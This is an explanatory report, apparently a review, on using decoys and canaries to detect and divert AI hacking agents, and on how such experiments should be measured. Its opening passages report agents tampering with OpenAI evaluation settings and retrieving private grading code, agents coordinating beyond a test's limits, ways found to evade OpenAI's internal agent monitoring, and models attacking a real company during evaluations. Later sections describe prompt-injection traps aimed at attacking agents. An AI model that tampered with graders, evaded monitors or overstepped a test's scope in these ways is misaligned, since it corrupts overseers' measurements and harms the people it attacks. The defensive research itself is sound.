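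The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents used the work of others to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The case is strong evidence that agents can break into a real company's systems without anyone choosing that company as a target. It is weaker evidence about what one agent can do alone, because hundreds took part and could use each other's discoveries. Most benchmarks run each agent separately, so they would not show this kind of cooperation. Cooperation could also change how well deception works, because agents that share notes could spread either a false belief about a decoy or a warning about it.

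Other incidents were smaller. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its exercise with seven models. These occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8%). With so few runs, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%.

The two rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but they do not show that one organisation's agents were that much safer. Anthropic counted incidents, while the AI Security Institute counted runs with any action outside the rules, and one set-up can give agents far more opportunities to break the rules than another. The rates also depend on how much effort went into reading the records. Reading 141,006 runs at one minute each would take a person about 2,350 hours, so reviewers have to rely on software to find suspicious ones. Milner and colleagues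 found with unearned flags that a simple search for suspicious commands can fail to separate good runs from bad ones.

### Containing a test

A written rule is not enough to keep an agent within the limits of a test. In Yu and colleagues' study, agents made attempts on targets that the rules had forbidden. A block enforced by software outside the agent works whether the agent misunderstood, forgot or ignored the rule.

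At Hugging Face, the separation between agents failed as well. A test designer may check that each agent is confined but overlook a place where all of them can leave messages. In that case, 1,200 agents end up working together in a test planned for agents working alone. Agents could communicate through any service they share, so it makes sense to test the barriers between them as well as the barrier around them.

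Grading software also needs protection. CAISI and Milner et al. had already found that agents pick up exposed answers inside a test. In July, agents searched for the grading code and changed the evaluation's settings, which makes the scores unreliable even if no outside system is harmed. Keeping the grader on a system that agents cannot reach would protect both the scores and the people who run the test.

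Barriers can fail, so someone must also be able to notice and stop a run. In the Stanford study, one person watched each agent and could cut its connection. That is impractical with a thousand agents, and large developers use automated monitoring instead. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI was using in July to watch its internal agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since written in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

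## How evaluators measure whether deception derails an agent

Records of real intrusions lack a comparison group, so researchers have agents attack test systems with and without deception and compare the results. There is no standard way to do this, and *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) describes the methods for measuring deception's effectiveness as underdeveloped. Recent studies differ in what they compare, what they count and how often they repeat each run, so their main results can seldom be compared.

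### Control arms

The control arm of an experiment is the set of runs without the deception under test. Tracebit explains in *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* (2026) that evaluators who skip the control arm could mistake a difficult scenario or a lucky run for an effect of deception. In Tracebit's control runs, an agent takes about 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise a simulated company. Tracebit then adds a trap and keeps the model, provider, prompt and time limit the same.

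A control arm may still contain some deception. In Tracebit's October study, the control environment already had ordinary canaries, and the company added nine new traps, one at a time and then all together. The results therefore show what the new traps add to canaries, but don't measure how well canaries work on their own.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) compared a honeypot with no defence and with two simpler forms of deception. The honeypot, also called AgentTrap, adapts its answers to the agent's behaviour and eventually tries to get the agent to hand over its own access key. Agents broke into the real application in 46 of 48 runs with no defence, 44 with a fixed deceptive answer, 43 with an adaptive version that always asked for the key after three interactions, and 38 with AgentTrap. AgentTrap's advantage was therefore eight runs over no defence, but five or six over the simpler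 defences.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a defence that detects an attacker and sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. They compared two versions of this defence against having no defence, but they did not test a system that detected the same requests and simply blocked them. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether moving an attacker to a copy works better than blocking it.

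### Paired tasks, budgets and repeated runs

Some tasks are much harder than others, so testing a defence on hard tasks and the control on easy ones would be misleading. In a paired design, the agent attacks the same tasks in every arm, and the researchers compare the outcomes task by task. Evidence that the defence changed the outcome comes only from discordant pairs, in which the agent succeeded on a task in one arm but not the other.

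The arms also need equal budgets. In the AgentSnare experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the same prompt, tools, stopping rule and limit of 200 tool calls in every arm. Measuring the budget in calls or in time can favour one kind of decoy. A fake service that answers slowly uses up time but few calls, while a folder full of short fake files uses up calls but little time.

Roh and colleagues gave the attack framework ARTEX 20 minutes in tests without deception and 25 minutes in tests with it. The decoys used up part of the extra time by delaying some of their responses by two to four seconds. More time helps the attacker, so the longer limit cannot explain a fall in break-ins to the real application, but it may have increased the number of successful attacks on the copy.

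Agents vary from run to run, and the studies handle this very differently:

| Study | Control arm | Repeats in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSnare | No defence | 3 runs for each of 4 models on each of 15 applications |
| Wang, Yu and Sun, AgentTrap | No defence | 3 runs for each of 16 pairings of agent and model, all on one flaw |
| Roh and colleagues | No defence | 1 run per task, in experiments of 40, 40 and 20 tasks |
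| Tracebit, October 2026 | Ordinary canaries | About 10 runs for each of 7 models |

Three runs are too few to measure any one agent's success rate precisely. An agent that succeeds three times out of three could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 44%, so a drop from three successes to two may be chance. Combining all 48 runs in an arm of the AgentTrap experiment gives only limited help because the runs are not independent. Five of the eight break-ins that AgentTrap prevented involved one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in two scaffolds. Wang, Yu and Sun plan to repeat each test many more times and to include other kinds of flaw.

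Repeated runs are only useful if nothing carries over from one to the next. Tracebit found that agents were using footholds left by earlier agents, and it now starts each run on a clean copy of the environment. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX kept a single memory throughout, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned records from other tasks. These records could have helped or misled the agent. The fall in break-ins remained significant after the researchers excluded the tasks for which ARTEX had records of the same flaw.

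### Ground truth at the target

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what happened. Happe and Cito's smallest model often reported attacks that had not taken place, even without decoys. Decoys make the problem worse, because everything the agent observes may indicate that it has succeeded.

Researchers therefore record the outcome on the system under attack. Ghifiardi used the target's log of the keys each client presented and the records the client received. Wang and colleagues (AgentSnare) and Roh and colleagues used CVE-Bench's grading program.

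These checks can fail too. Tracebit found that its scoring code had missed attacks that agents completed, and a missed attack looks the same in the results as a successful defence. If a trap pushes agents towards unusual routes, the code may miss more attacks in the arm with deception than in the control.

When an experiment uses a copied application, the grader has to distinguish the copy from the original, so Roh and colleagues put a different secret on each. They checked this on fresh installations of 20 tasks, where the grader for the real application always accepted the real secret and never accepted the copy's.

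### Compromise, deflection and false findings

Real compromise is the outcome that matters most to a defender. Roh and colleagues count a compromise as real when the grader confirms a harmful effect on the real application, or when the real secret reaches the attacker before the defence has moved it to the copy.

A drop in compromises of the real application could mean that attacks failed or that they succeeded against a copy of it instead. Roh and colleagues call a run deflected if the exploit worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact. Their third category covers runs in which no exploit worked on either.

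Suppose an agent compromises the real application in 12 of 20 tasks in the control arm and in none in the arm with deception. If it succeeds on the decoy copy in 12 tasks, the defence has probably moved the attacks without making them harder, whereas if it succeeds there in only two, the defence has mostly stopped them. A fair comparison with the control arm therefore counts every task in which an exploit worked on either the real application or the copy. The distinction matters to the defender because a deflected agent has a working exploit, which might succeed if the agent later reached the real application from a new address.

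When several defences all reduce real compromise to zero, that measure cannot distinguish between them. Roh and colleagues therefore also measure how close the attacker came, by counting the requests and seconds before the defence identified the attacker and the harmful requests that reached the real application in that time. A defence that reacts to the sixth request has a wider safety margin than one that reacts after several attempted exploits, even if both prevent compromise.

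False findings are another sign that deception worked. Roh and colleagues planted fake secrets and sorted each run in which one turned up:

- **Reported:** the agent recorded the fake secret as a finding and did not question it.
- **Doubted:** the agent recorded it but called it a decoy or not real.
- **Only seen:** the secret appeared in a tool's output, but the agent never recorded it.

Only the first category counts as a false finding. This is sensible, because an agent that merely downloads a file with a fake password in it has not been fooled. But the count is rough, because the software captured one value per run and could miss other false findings in the same report. A language model also helped with the sorting, and no second person checked it. The researchers also had to collect results from their two attackers differently, since one wrote its answer to a file and the other wrote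 a report.

### Time, cost and early warning

Tracebit measures delay as the time an agent takes to reach its first of nine objectives, which include reading protected data, running code and gaining more privileges. It averages this time only over runs that reached an objective, so the average can fall even when a trap stops most attacks. Suppose all ten control runs succeed after ten minutes. With a trap, three runs avoid it and succeed after eight minutes, while the other seven never succeed. The average falls from ten minutes to eight. Tracebit also publishes progress curves that include every run, which avoids this problem.

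Total running time in Tracebit's study includes work an agent does after reaching an objective, so a trap can double that time without delaying the first success.

Cost per objective is the total spending on model fees, including fees for failed runs, divided by the number of confirmed objectives. It rises when runs cost more or when the agent completes fewer objectives. With all nine traps in place, average spending on OpenAI's Astra rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run, while completed objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The cost per objective therefore rose more than eightfold, from about $2.30 to nearly $20, although spending per run rose only about fourfold.

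Evaluators usually judge canaries by whether the alert comes before the harm. In an earlier benchmark of ten models and 951 runs, Tracebit (2026) found that agents that gained administrator rights took 14 minutes on average to do so. Canaries warned the defender first in 95.9% of those runs, a median of eight minutes before the first critical action.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly enough. In *Context bombs*, a post on Tracebit's site, Cox (2026) calls eight minutes an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack. Software can respond much faster. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an alert from a fake login service led the system to refuse the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single scripted test, so it shows that such a fast response is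 possible but not that it is typical.

### AgentSnare's three measures

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how a decoy affects the whole course of an attack, as well as its result. For the AgentSnare study, they labelled every tool call by its target: the real application, the decoy or something else, such as processing files on the agent's own machine. They then defined three measures, which they call Delay, Divert and Defuse:

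$$\text{Delay} = \frac{D}{T} \qquad \text{Divert} = \frac{D_{\text{after}}}{T-\tau} \qquad \text{Defuse} = \frac{P_D}{P}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tool calls in the run, and $D$ is the number that went to the decoy. The agent first entered the decoy at call $\tau$, and $D_{\text{after}}$ is the number of later calls that went there. $P$ is the number of times the agent claimed to have finished its task, and $P_D$ is the number of those claims based on evidence from the decoy.

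Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and first enters the decoy at call 20. Of the remaining 80 calls, 48 go to the decoy. Counting call 20, that makes 49 decoy calls out of 100, so Delay is 49%. Divert counts only the calls after the first entry, so it is 48/80, or 60%. If the agent claims success five times and four of those claims rest on fake evidence, Defuse is 80%. These figures are close to AgentSnare's averages.

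The measures capture different things, so an agent can score low on Delay but high on another. It might enter a decoy late and stay there, which gives a high Divert, or spend little time in the decoy but believe what it found, which gives a high Defuse.

None of the three metrics shows whether the real application is safe. An agent could break into it on the tenth call and spend the next 90 in the decoy, for a Delay of 90%. The name "Delay" is also a little misleading. A run without a decoy cannot send calls to one, so the metric has no control and does not show how much the decoy prolonged the attack. Some of the absorbed calls might have gone to dead ends anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore also report real compromise, which can be compared with the control arm.

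### *Optional Traps* and the hardening-only arm

Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (November 2026) illustrates how a control arm can change a conclusion. Its target was a mock service that held made-up records. Anyone with a valid key could export them, and a debugging page leaked such a key.

In the first experiment, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leak, including a backup file with a canary key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked the service once with no decoys, once with static decoys and once with adaptive ones. In both runs with decoys, it went to the leaked key, exported the records after six requests and never touched a decoy. In the run without decoys, it tried the key at the wrong addresses and ran out of time after 18 requests. The model did better with decoys, but with only one run per condition, the difference could be due to an accident, such as trying a wrong address,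 rather than to the decoys.

Ghifiardi then replaced the leak with a canary key. The next experiment used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model in 60 sessions, split equally among three conditions. "Hardening" here means making the debugging page unavailable.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with a real export | Sessions in which the attacker was identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
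| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening plus canary | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi ran sessions in sets of three, each under a different condition. The sessions in a set shared a task and a random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices), and the order of the conditions rotated. Each session allowed up to eight requests, eight turns, 30,000 tokens and 90 seconds. The agent was told where to look for a key and where to use it, so the experiment tested whether it could exploit a weakness, not whether it could find one.

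The middle row shows that closing the leak was enough to cut theft from 100% to zero. Without that row, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of the canary. The canary identified the attacker, which the hardened service alone could not do. In 19 sessions the agent used the fake key, and the system blocked that client for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the fake key but presented a different, unrecognised key, then kept requesting a page that did not exist.

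Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses and that deception mainly adds detection. This is right for the service in the experiment, but the design gave deception nothing to prevent. Once the leak was closed, the agent had no planted route to a valid key, and exports could not fall below zero. On a system with a second weakness, blocking a client that used the canary might have stopped a later theft. The scripted test with the fake login service suggests this, because the attacker in that test already held a valid key and lost access only after the alert.

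### What the p-value and the interval mean

Ghifiardi used an exact McNemar test to compare the first and third rows of the table. The test uses only discordant pairs. If the defence made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the agent succeeded only without the defence, and $c$ the number in which it succeeded only with it. When all the discordant pairs go the same way, so that $c = 0$ and $b$ is at least 1, the two-sided p-value is

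$$p = 2 \times 0.5^{\,b}$$

All 20 pairs were discordant in the same direction, so

$$p = 2 \times 0.5^{20} \approx 0.0000019$$

If the defence had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 524,000 experiments. This figure is not the probability that the defence is useless, and it does not show which part of the defence worked, because the third condition included both hardening and a canary. There were no discordant pairs between hardening alone and hardening plus a canary (p = 1). The experiment therefore found no evidence that the canary reduced exports further, but it did not rule out that a canary could.

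The formula also shows that a result needs at least six discordant pairs to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Five pairs in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031.

A confidence interval answers a different question, namely how high the true success rate could be when no attack in the sample succeeded. For zero successes in $n$ sessions, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

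$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96. With 20 sessions, this is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%. The results are therefore compatible with a defence that never fails and with one that fails about once in six attacks. If the true rate were 16.1%, all 20 attacks would still fail about 3% of the time. To bring the upper end down to 5%, Ghifiardi would have needed about 73 sessions without a single export.

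Roh and colleagues use another standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives 16.8% for the same result. The difference doesn't matter in practice. For the 19 of 20 sessions in which the canary identified the attacker, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

These intervals cover only chance variation under the experiment's conditions. Ghifiardi ran one small model on one task, at a setting that makes its output fairly predictable. A thousand more sessions would narrow the intervals but not show what a larger model would do on another system.

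### Weak agents

If an agent cannot break into a system, any defence of that system will look effective. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, several agents attacked at once and exported nothing, mainly because all 90 of their export requests went to an address that did not exist. In another, six agents shared one computer, and each had time for only about five turns before the session ended.

To guard against this in the 60-session experiment, Ghifiardi decided in advance that the result would count only if the agent succeeded in at least 80% of the sessions without a defence.

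AgentSnare's results show why such a rule matters. With AgentSnare in place, none of the four models broke into a real application. Without a defence, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of the 15 applications, GLM-5.3 exploited 11, GPT-5.4 three and MiniMax M3 two. A McNemar test on each model's results gives p-values of about 0.0002 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.001 for GLM-5.3, but 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for MiniMax M3. Nearly all the evidence that AgentSnare protects applications therefore comes from the first two models.

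An agent's weakness can also affect the other measures. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of claims based on decoy evidence, at 96.5%, possibly because an agent that seldom breaks into the real application has few genuine successes to report.

### Refusals

Many models refuse some requests to attack computer systems. If a model refuses after reading a planted document, an evaluator might record that the document misled it, although the model may have refused because the task appeared harmful. The provider hosting the model may also block requests. Tracebit's October study excluded refusals, provider blocks and technical failures from its results rather than counting them as successful defence.

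Tracebit's July study tried to make agents refuse to continue. Cox describes short texts intended to set off a model's safety training, which cut the share of runs that gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%. Because this result depends on safety training, it does not show that agents believe false information, and an attacker might avoid the effect by choosing another model.

Excluding refusals can make the arms less alike than they were at the start. If a trap makes refusals more common, the remaining runs may come from a different mix of models, or from models that happened to be less cautious.

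A refusal to attack helps the defender, but "refusal" can also mean that the deception failed. Some of the models in the AgentTrap study recognised the request for their access key as a trick and refused to hand it over. They then attacked the real application, and most of those attacks succeeded.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

In the trial where Ghifiardi's legitimate agent used a planted key, five of the six agents lost their access, including the legitimate one. An evaluator who counted every blocked agent as a captured attacker would have been wrong about one of the five.

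The error could be far larger on a real system, where legitimate sessions greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions with legitimate agents and ten with attackers. If a canary flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of the legitimate agents, it produces about ten correct alerts and 100 false ones. Experiments that include only attackers cannot measure false alerts.

Roh and colleagues sent an automated visitor through each application after every run with deception, and their defence never mistook it for an attacker. But this visitor only followed links, whereas a customer's agent might also log in, search or upload something. Ghifiardi recommends treating a visitor's use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways the defender can easily reverse.

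### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks its surroundings are artificial. Tracebit's agents sometimes noticed their cloud environment was fake. The company now gives each environment about 300 resources and a coherent story about what the business does and who works there.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the reverse mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison,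 but they show that models can respond very differently to similar evidence.

Even with a full record of an agent's actions, it is hard to tell what the agent believed. In its *Incident Report* on the exercise with 122 runs, AISI could not be certain when the agents thought they were in a fictional test, and its analysis gave mixed results.

This uncertainty could bias experiments with decoys in either direction. An agent that thinks it is playing a game risks little by trying a suspicious password, so it may set off more canaries in a laboratory than it would in a real company. But it may also expect the game's designers to have planted tricks, and avoid things it would otherwise trust.

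### What the attacker knows

In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), knowledge of honeypots raised the share of honeypots that agents identified from 19% to 97%. A study that tests only unsuspecting agents may therefore overstate how well a decoy would work once attackers expect it.

Evaluators therefore have to give the agent identically worded instructions in every arm. Roh and colleagues told the attacking agents in every arm, including the control, to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. That instruction cannot explain the differences between the arms, although it may have made all the agents more cautious.

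Research on human attackers has varied what they know about deception separately from the deception itself. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, more than 130 professional testers each attacked a network that either had decoys or did not. The researchers either told them that there might be deception or said nothing about it. This design separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of expecting them. Decoys combined with a warning changed the attackers' behaviour the most, compared with having neither.

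Knowing about deception can thus help an attacker identify decoys but still hinder the attack, because an attacker who expects traps may hesitate over real targets. Cox reports a similar effect in agents, which were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes when Tracebit warned them about possible deception. Cox points out that defenders cannot easily use this effect because the attacker writes the agent's prompt.

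## Questionnaire experiments comparing models with human attackers

Defenders developed decoys to fool people, so a claim that models are especially easy to fool needs a human baseline. Live experiments with professional attackers are slow and expensive. The widest comparison of people and models uses a questionnaire, in which respondents read text from a computer system and mark what they would attack. Everyone sees the same material and a test takes less than an hour, but respondents only report what they would do.

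### The Tularosa study

The best live evidence about people comes from the experiment with more than 130 professional testers that varied whether the network had decoys and whether testers were warned of possible deception. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe its design in *The Tularosa Study*. Each tester spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half the testers, the network also had 50 decoys. These answered scans much as real machines would, but every exploit against them failed.

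The later analysis, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, covers 123 of the testers. It gives these averages for the number of successful exploits they reported:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The difference between having and not having decoys was statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect of a warning on its own.

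When testers with decoys on their network typed a command containing a machine's address, the address belonged to a decoy 52% of the time. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is roughly what one would expect from testers who could not tell decoys from real machines. Only one tester identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Every tester who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But alerts were easy to set off, because a single packet sent to a decoy raised the mildest one, and an ordinary network scan sends a packet to every machine.

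The warning made testers touch a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average instead of 21, but fewer warned testers went on to try logging in to one (11, compared with 22 unwarned testers). The testers faced no penalty for getting caught, so some may have looked for the decoys out of curiosity. One wrote that they had "wasted a lot of time looking for the deception".

### The original Honeyquest

Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, looked for a way to test decoys without building them. They prepared 174 snapshots of the kind of text an attacker sees while exploring a system: lists of files, web server settings, and the requests and responses between a browser and a website. Eighty were neutral, 23 contained a sign of a real weakness, and 71 contained a planted trap. Respondents could put an exploit mark on any line they would attack and a trap mark on any line they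 would avoid. They could mark several lines or none.

The 47 respondents were 12 players from a hacking competition team, most of them graduate students, and 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products. They knew that some snapshots contained traps. They gave 3,669 answers and spent a median of 19 seconds on each snapshot.

The human attackers marked the trap for attack in 37% of their answers to snapshots that had one, and marked it as a trap in 15%. They marked the real weakness for attack in 44% of their answers to the risky snapshots, but they also marked something for attack in 44% of their answers to the neutral snapshots. Some told the researchers afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little.

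Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether traps divert attention from real weaknesses. They showed people the same risky snapshot with and without a trap, and collected 216 pairs of answers. People marked the real weakness in 87 answers without the trap and in 68 with it, a relative drop of 22%. In 28 pairs, the person marked the weakness only without the trap, and in nine pairs only with it. A split this uneven would be unlikely to happen by chance (p = 0.0013).

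However, the effect may not apply to decoys in general. The researchers tested only five traps this way, and only two had a significant effect on their own. Both were fake entries in a web server's response.

### *Honeyquest for LLMs*

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same 174 snapshots to 21 models from ten providers. Their employer, the security company Horizon3, summarises the results in the white paper *Hacking the Hackers* and counts 10,962 decisions, which works out at three answers per model to each snapshot. Every model got the same fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, according to hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026). Prinos and colleagues compared the models with Kahlhofer and colleagues' 47 respondents rather than recruiting new people.

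| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the trap for attack: | | |
| in file lists | 82% | 42% |
| in web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| in website responses | 84% | 36% |
| in website requests | 70% | 30% |
| in all snapshots with a trap | 78.5% | 37% |
| Marked the real weakness for attack | 77.6% | 44% |

All 21 models took the bait more often than people did on average. Their rates ranged from 61% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 92% (four models). The human figure is the average for all 47 respondents, few of whom seem to attack systems for a living, although the white paper attributes it to "the best human attackers".

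The gap is also smaller for the most conspicuous bait, such as fake keys and passwords. Models took this bait 83% to 100% of the time. The white paper states that people "recognize" it 46% to 66% of the time, but those percentages match how often Kahlhofer and colleagues' respondents took it.

The white paper concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, but its own figures give some reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for traps 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. The rate for OpenAI's models also dropped, from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Two families of models are not enough to establish a trend, but it would be risky to assume that the 78.5% figure still holds for newer models, such as the two that solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range.

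*Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes the high rates to models learning from public security research and therefore going for the kinds of targets it describes, such as exposed login details. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The two models with extra security training took the bait 72% and 63% of the time, less than average, which his explanation would not lead us to expect. They are also small models, though, and may have noticed less.

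The models may also simply mark more lines than people do. They marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, and a respondent who marked every line would score 100% on both. Comparing how often models and people marked something in the neutral snapshots would help check this. People did so 44% of the time, but the white paper does not give the figure for models. Without it, the results show that models readily mark anything that looks promising, but not that they are especially prone to marking traps.

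### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

The models explained their answers, so Prinos and colleagues could compare what a model wrote about a snapshot with what it marked. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time and as something to avoid only 20% of the time. In one case, a model wrote "This is an obvious honeypot" about a file whose name suggested it contained passwords, then marked the file for attack.

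Other examples in the white paper are less clear. In one snapshot, Kimi K2.5 described two lines as bait but attacked a third, which it had described as a valuable target and which was also a trap. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked an extremely old web server that it thought might be a honeypot. That server version is one of the real weaknesses in the original Honeyquest, so the model was right to attack it. If the 73.4% includes many cases like these, it overstates how often models knowingly attack a trap.

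Prinos and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.08, p = 0.73) between recognising traps and avoiding them. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. The p-value is consistent with a comparison across the 21 models, and with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.49.

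A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a given model is less likely to attack the lines it suspects. It could be, even if the models that mention traps most often also mark the most lines. The white paper's conclusion that recognition reveals "essentially nothing" about whether a model will resist is therefore too strong.

Attacking a suspected trap can be a sensible choice. Let $q$ be the probability that a line is a trap, $V$ the value of attacking it if it is real, and $C$ the cost of attacking it if it is a trap. An attack is worthwhile on average when

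$$(1-q)V > qC, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{V}{V+C}$$

If the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for a success, the attacker should avoid any target that is more likely than not to be a trap. If the penalty is nine times the reward, even a 10% chance of a trap is enough reason to stay away. The questionnaire had no penalty ($C = 0$), so it made sense to mark a line even when it was 99% likely to be a trap. A model that wrote "honeypot" and attacked anyway may have been following the logic of the task.

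The lack of a penalty cannot explain the whole difference between models and people, because people faced no penalty either. They may have penalized themselves for mistakes, though, since four of Kahlhofer and colleagues' respondents said they felt an urge to get the answers right. It is also unclear whether people, like models, sometimes recognize a trap and exploit it anyway, because their answers consisted only of marks. A person who thought "probably a trap, but worth a look" would have left the same exploit mark as someone who suspected nothing.

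### Detection without diversion

Traps did not distract the models from real weaknesses. People marked the real weakness 22% less often when the snapshot contained a trap, whereas models marked it 9.9% more often, an increase that was not statistically significant. Models often mark both the trap and the real weakness, but a person who skims a snapshot in 19 seconds may stop after finding one promising line.

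Defenders use decoys to detect attackers and to divert them from real targets. A decoy can detect an attacker who touches it just once, but it diverts the attacker only if it keeps them away from the real target. If a model attacks both a fake password and a real weakness in every run, the fake password will reveal each attack, but someone must respond to the alert in time to protect the real target. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend using bait as an alarm and assuming that the real target is still under attack.

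For detection, the difference between models and people may matter less than the headline figures suggest, because the chance that an attacker hits at least one trap rises quickly with the number of traps. If the traps were independent, five would catch about 90% of people and more than 99.9% of models. The true figures are probably lower, because an attacker who is wary of one trap is likely to be wary of the others. Still, a network with several traps should catch most attackers of either kind, as the alerts in the Tularosa study suggest.

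The result on diversion is harder to apply to real attacks. A respondent can mark a second line without losing anything, but an agent that follows a decoy uses up time, tokens and memory that it could have spent on the real target. The white paper argues that an AI attacker can pursue both at once because it works in parallel, but a test with single answers cannot show this. In Tracebit's October study, agents working over many steps completed fewer objectives when traps were present. Bait did not stop models from noticing real weaknesses in the questionnaire, but it may still stop an agent from reaching them.

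### Whether marking a line means attacking it

Kahlhofer and colleagues compared some of their results with an earlier field experiment, in which other researchers put files with tempting names on public file-sharing sites and recorded attempts to download them. Three of those names also appeared in Honeyquest, where people marked them for attack in 51%, 43% and 17% of answers. The download rates were 22%, 9% and 5%, so the order was the same but the survey rates were two to five times as high. Three items would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that a questionnaire can rank traps. Because the two experiments measured different things and gave such different rates, the comparison doesn't support treating 37% or 78.5% as the rate in a real attack.

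For models, there is more direct evidence that real agents touch bait. In November, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026) reported 59 runs of the attack framework ARTEX in a cloud environment. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. Tracebit chose where to put the canaries, but this result would be hard to explain if agents routinely avoided bait. The report does not show that the agents recognised the canaries before touching them, so it supports the claim about detection more than the claim about the gap between recognising bait and acting on that recognition.

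Agents can also behave more carefully than the questionnaire suggests. Some models refused AgentTrap's request for their access key, and Pasquini and colleagues note that attacking agents can avoid honeypots. An agent with tools can look for more evidence before acting, whereas a model filling in a questionnaire has to choose immediately. But an agent could also be less careful than the questionnaire suggests, because it can act on a suspicious file before thinking about it or forget a suspicion it wrote down 20 steps earlier.

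Another limitation is that the study used a single prompt. Small changes in wording can alter how freely a model marks lines. A real attacker could also tell an agent that setting off an alarm would end the operation, but the study included no such instruction. All respondents had to look for traps, so the study could not compare attackers who expected deception with those who did not. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with a Tracebit experiment in which a warning sharply reduced agents' success.

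Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject, since its page for *Hacking the Hackers* also advertises NodeZero, the company's automated security-testing product. This is a reason to treat the broader claims with care, but not to reject the measurements, which use another team's published questions and human data. Antani told reporters that well-placed deception and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but he conceded that a capable attacker might recognise the deception. Chee reports that Antani also urged organisations to keep fixing weaknesses and limiting access.

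## Experiments with decoys around web applications

Researchers have placed decoys in and around working systems and let agents attack, to test whether the decoys can stop an agent from exploiting a weakness as well as noticing it.

### Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*

In late 2024, several research groups independently began to use prompt injection against attacking agents, according to *Say Shibboleth*. One result was Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) introduced in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Mantis runs a decoy service, such as a file server with a weak login, alongside a machine's real services. When a visitor breaks into the decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. Ordinary visitors seldom break into services, so waiting for a break-in helps confirm that the visitor is an attacker. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer after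 making some progress.

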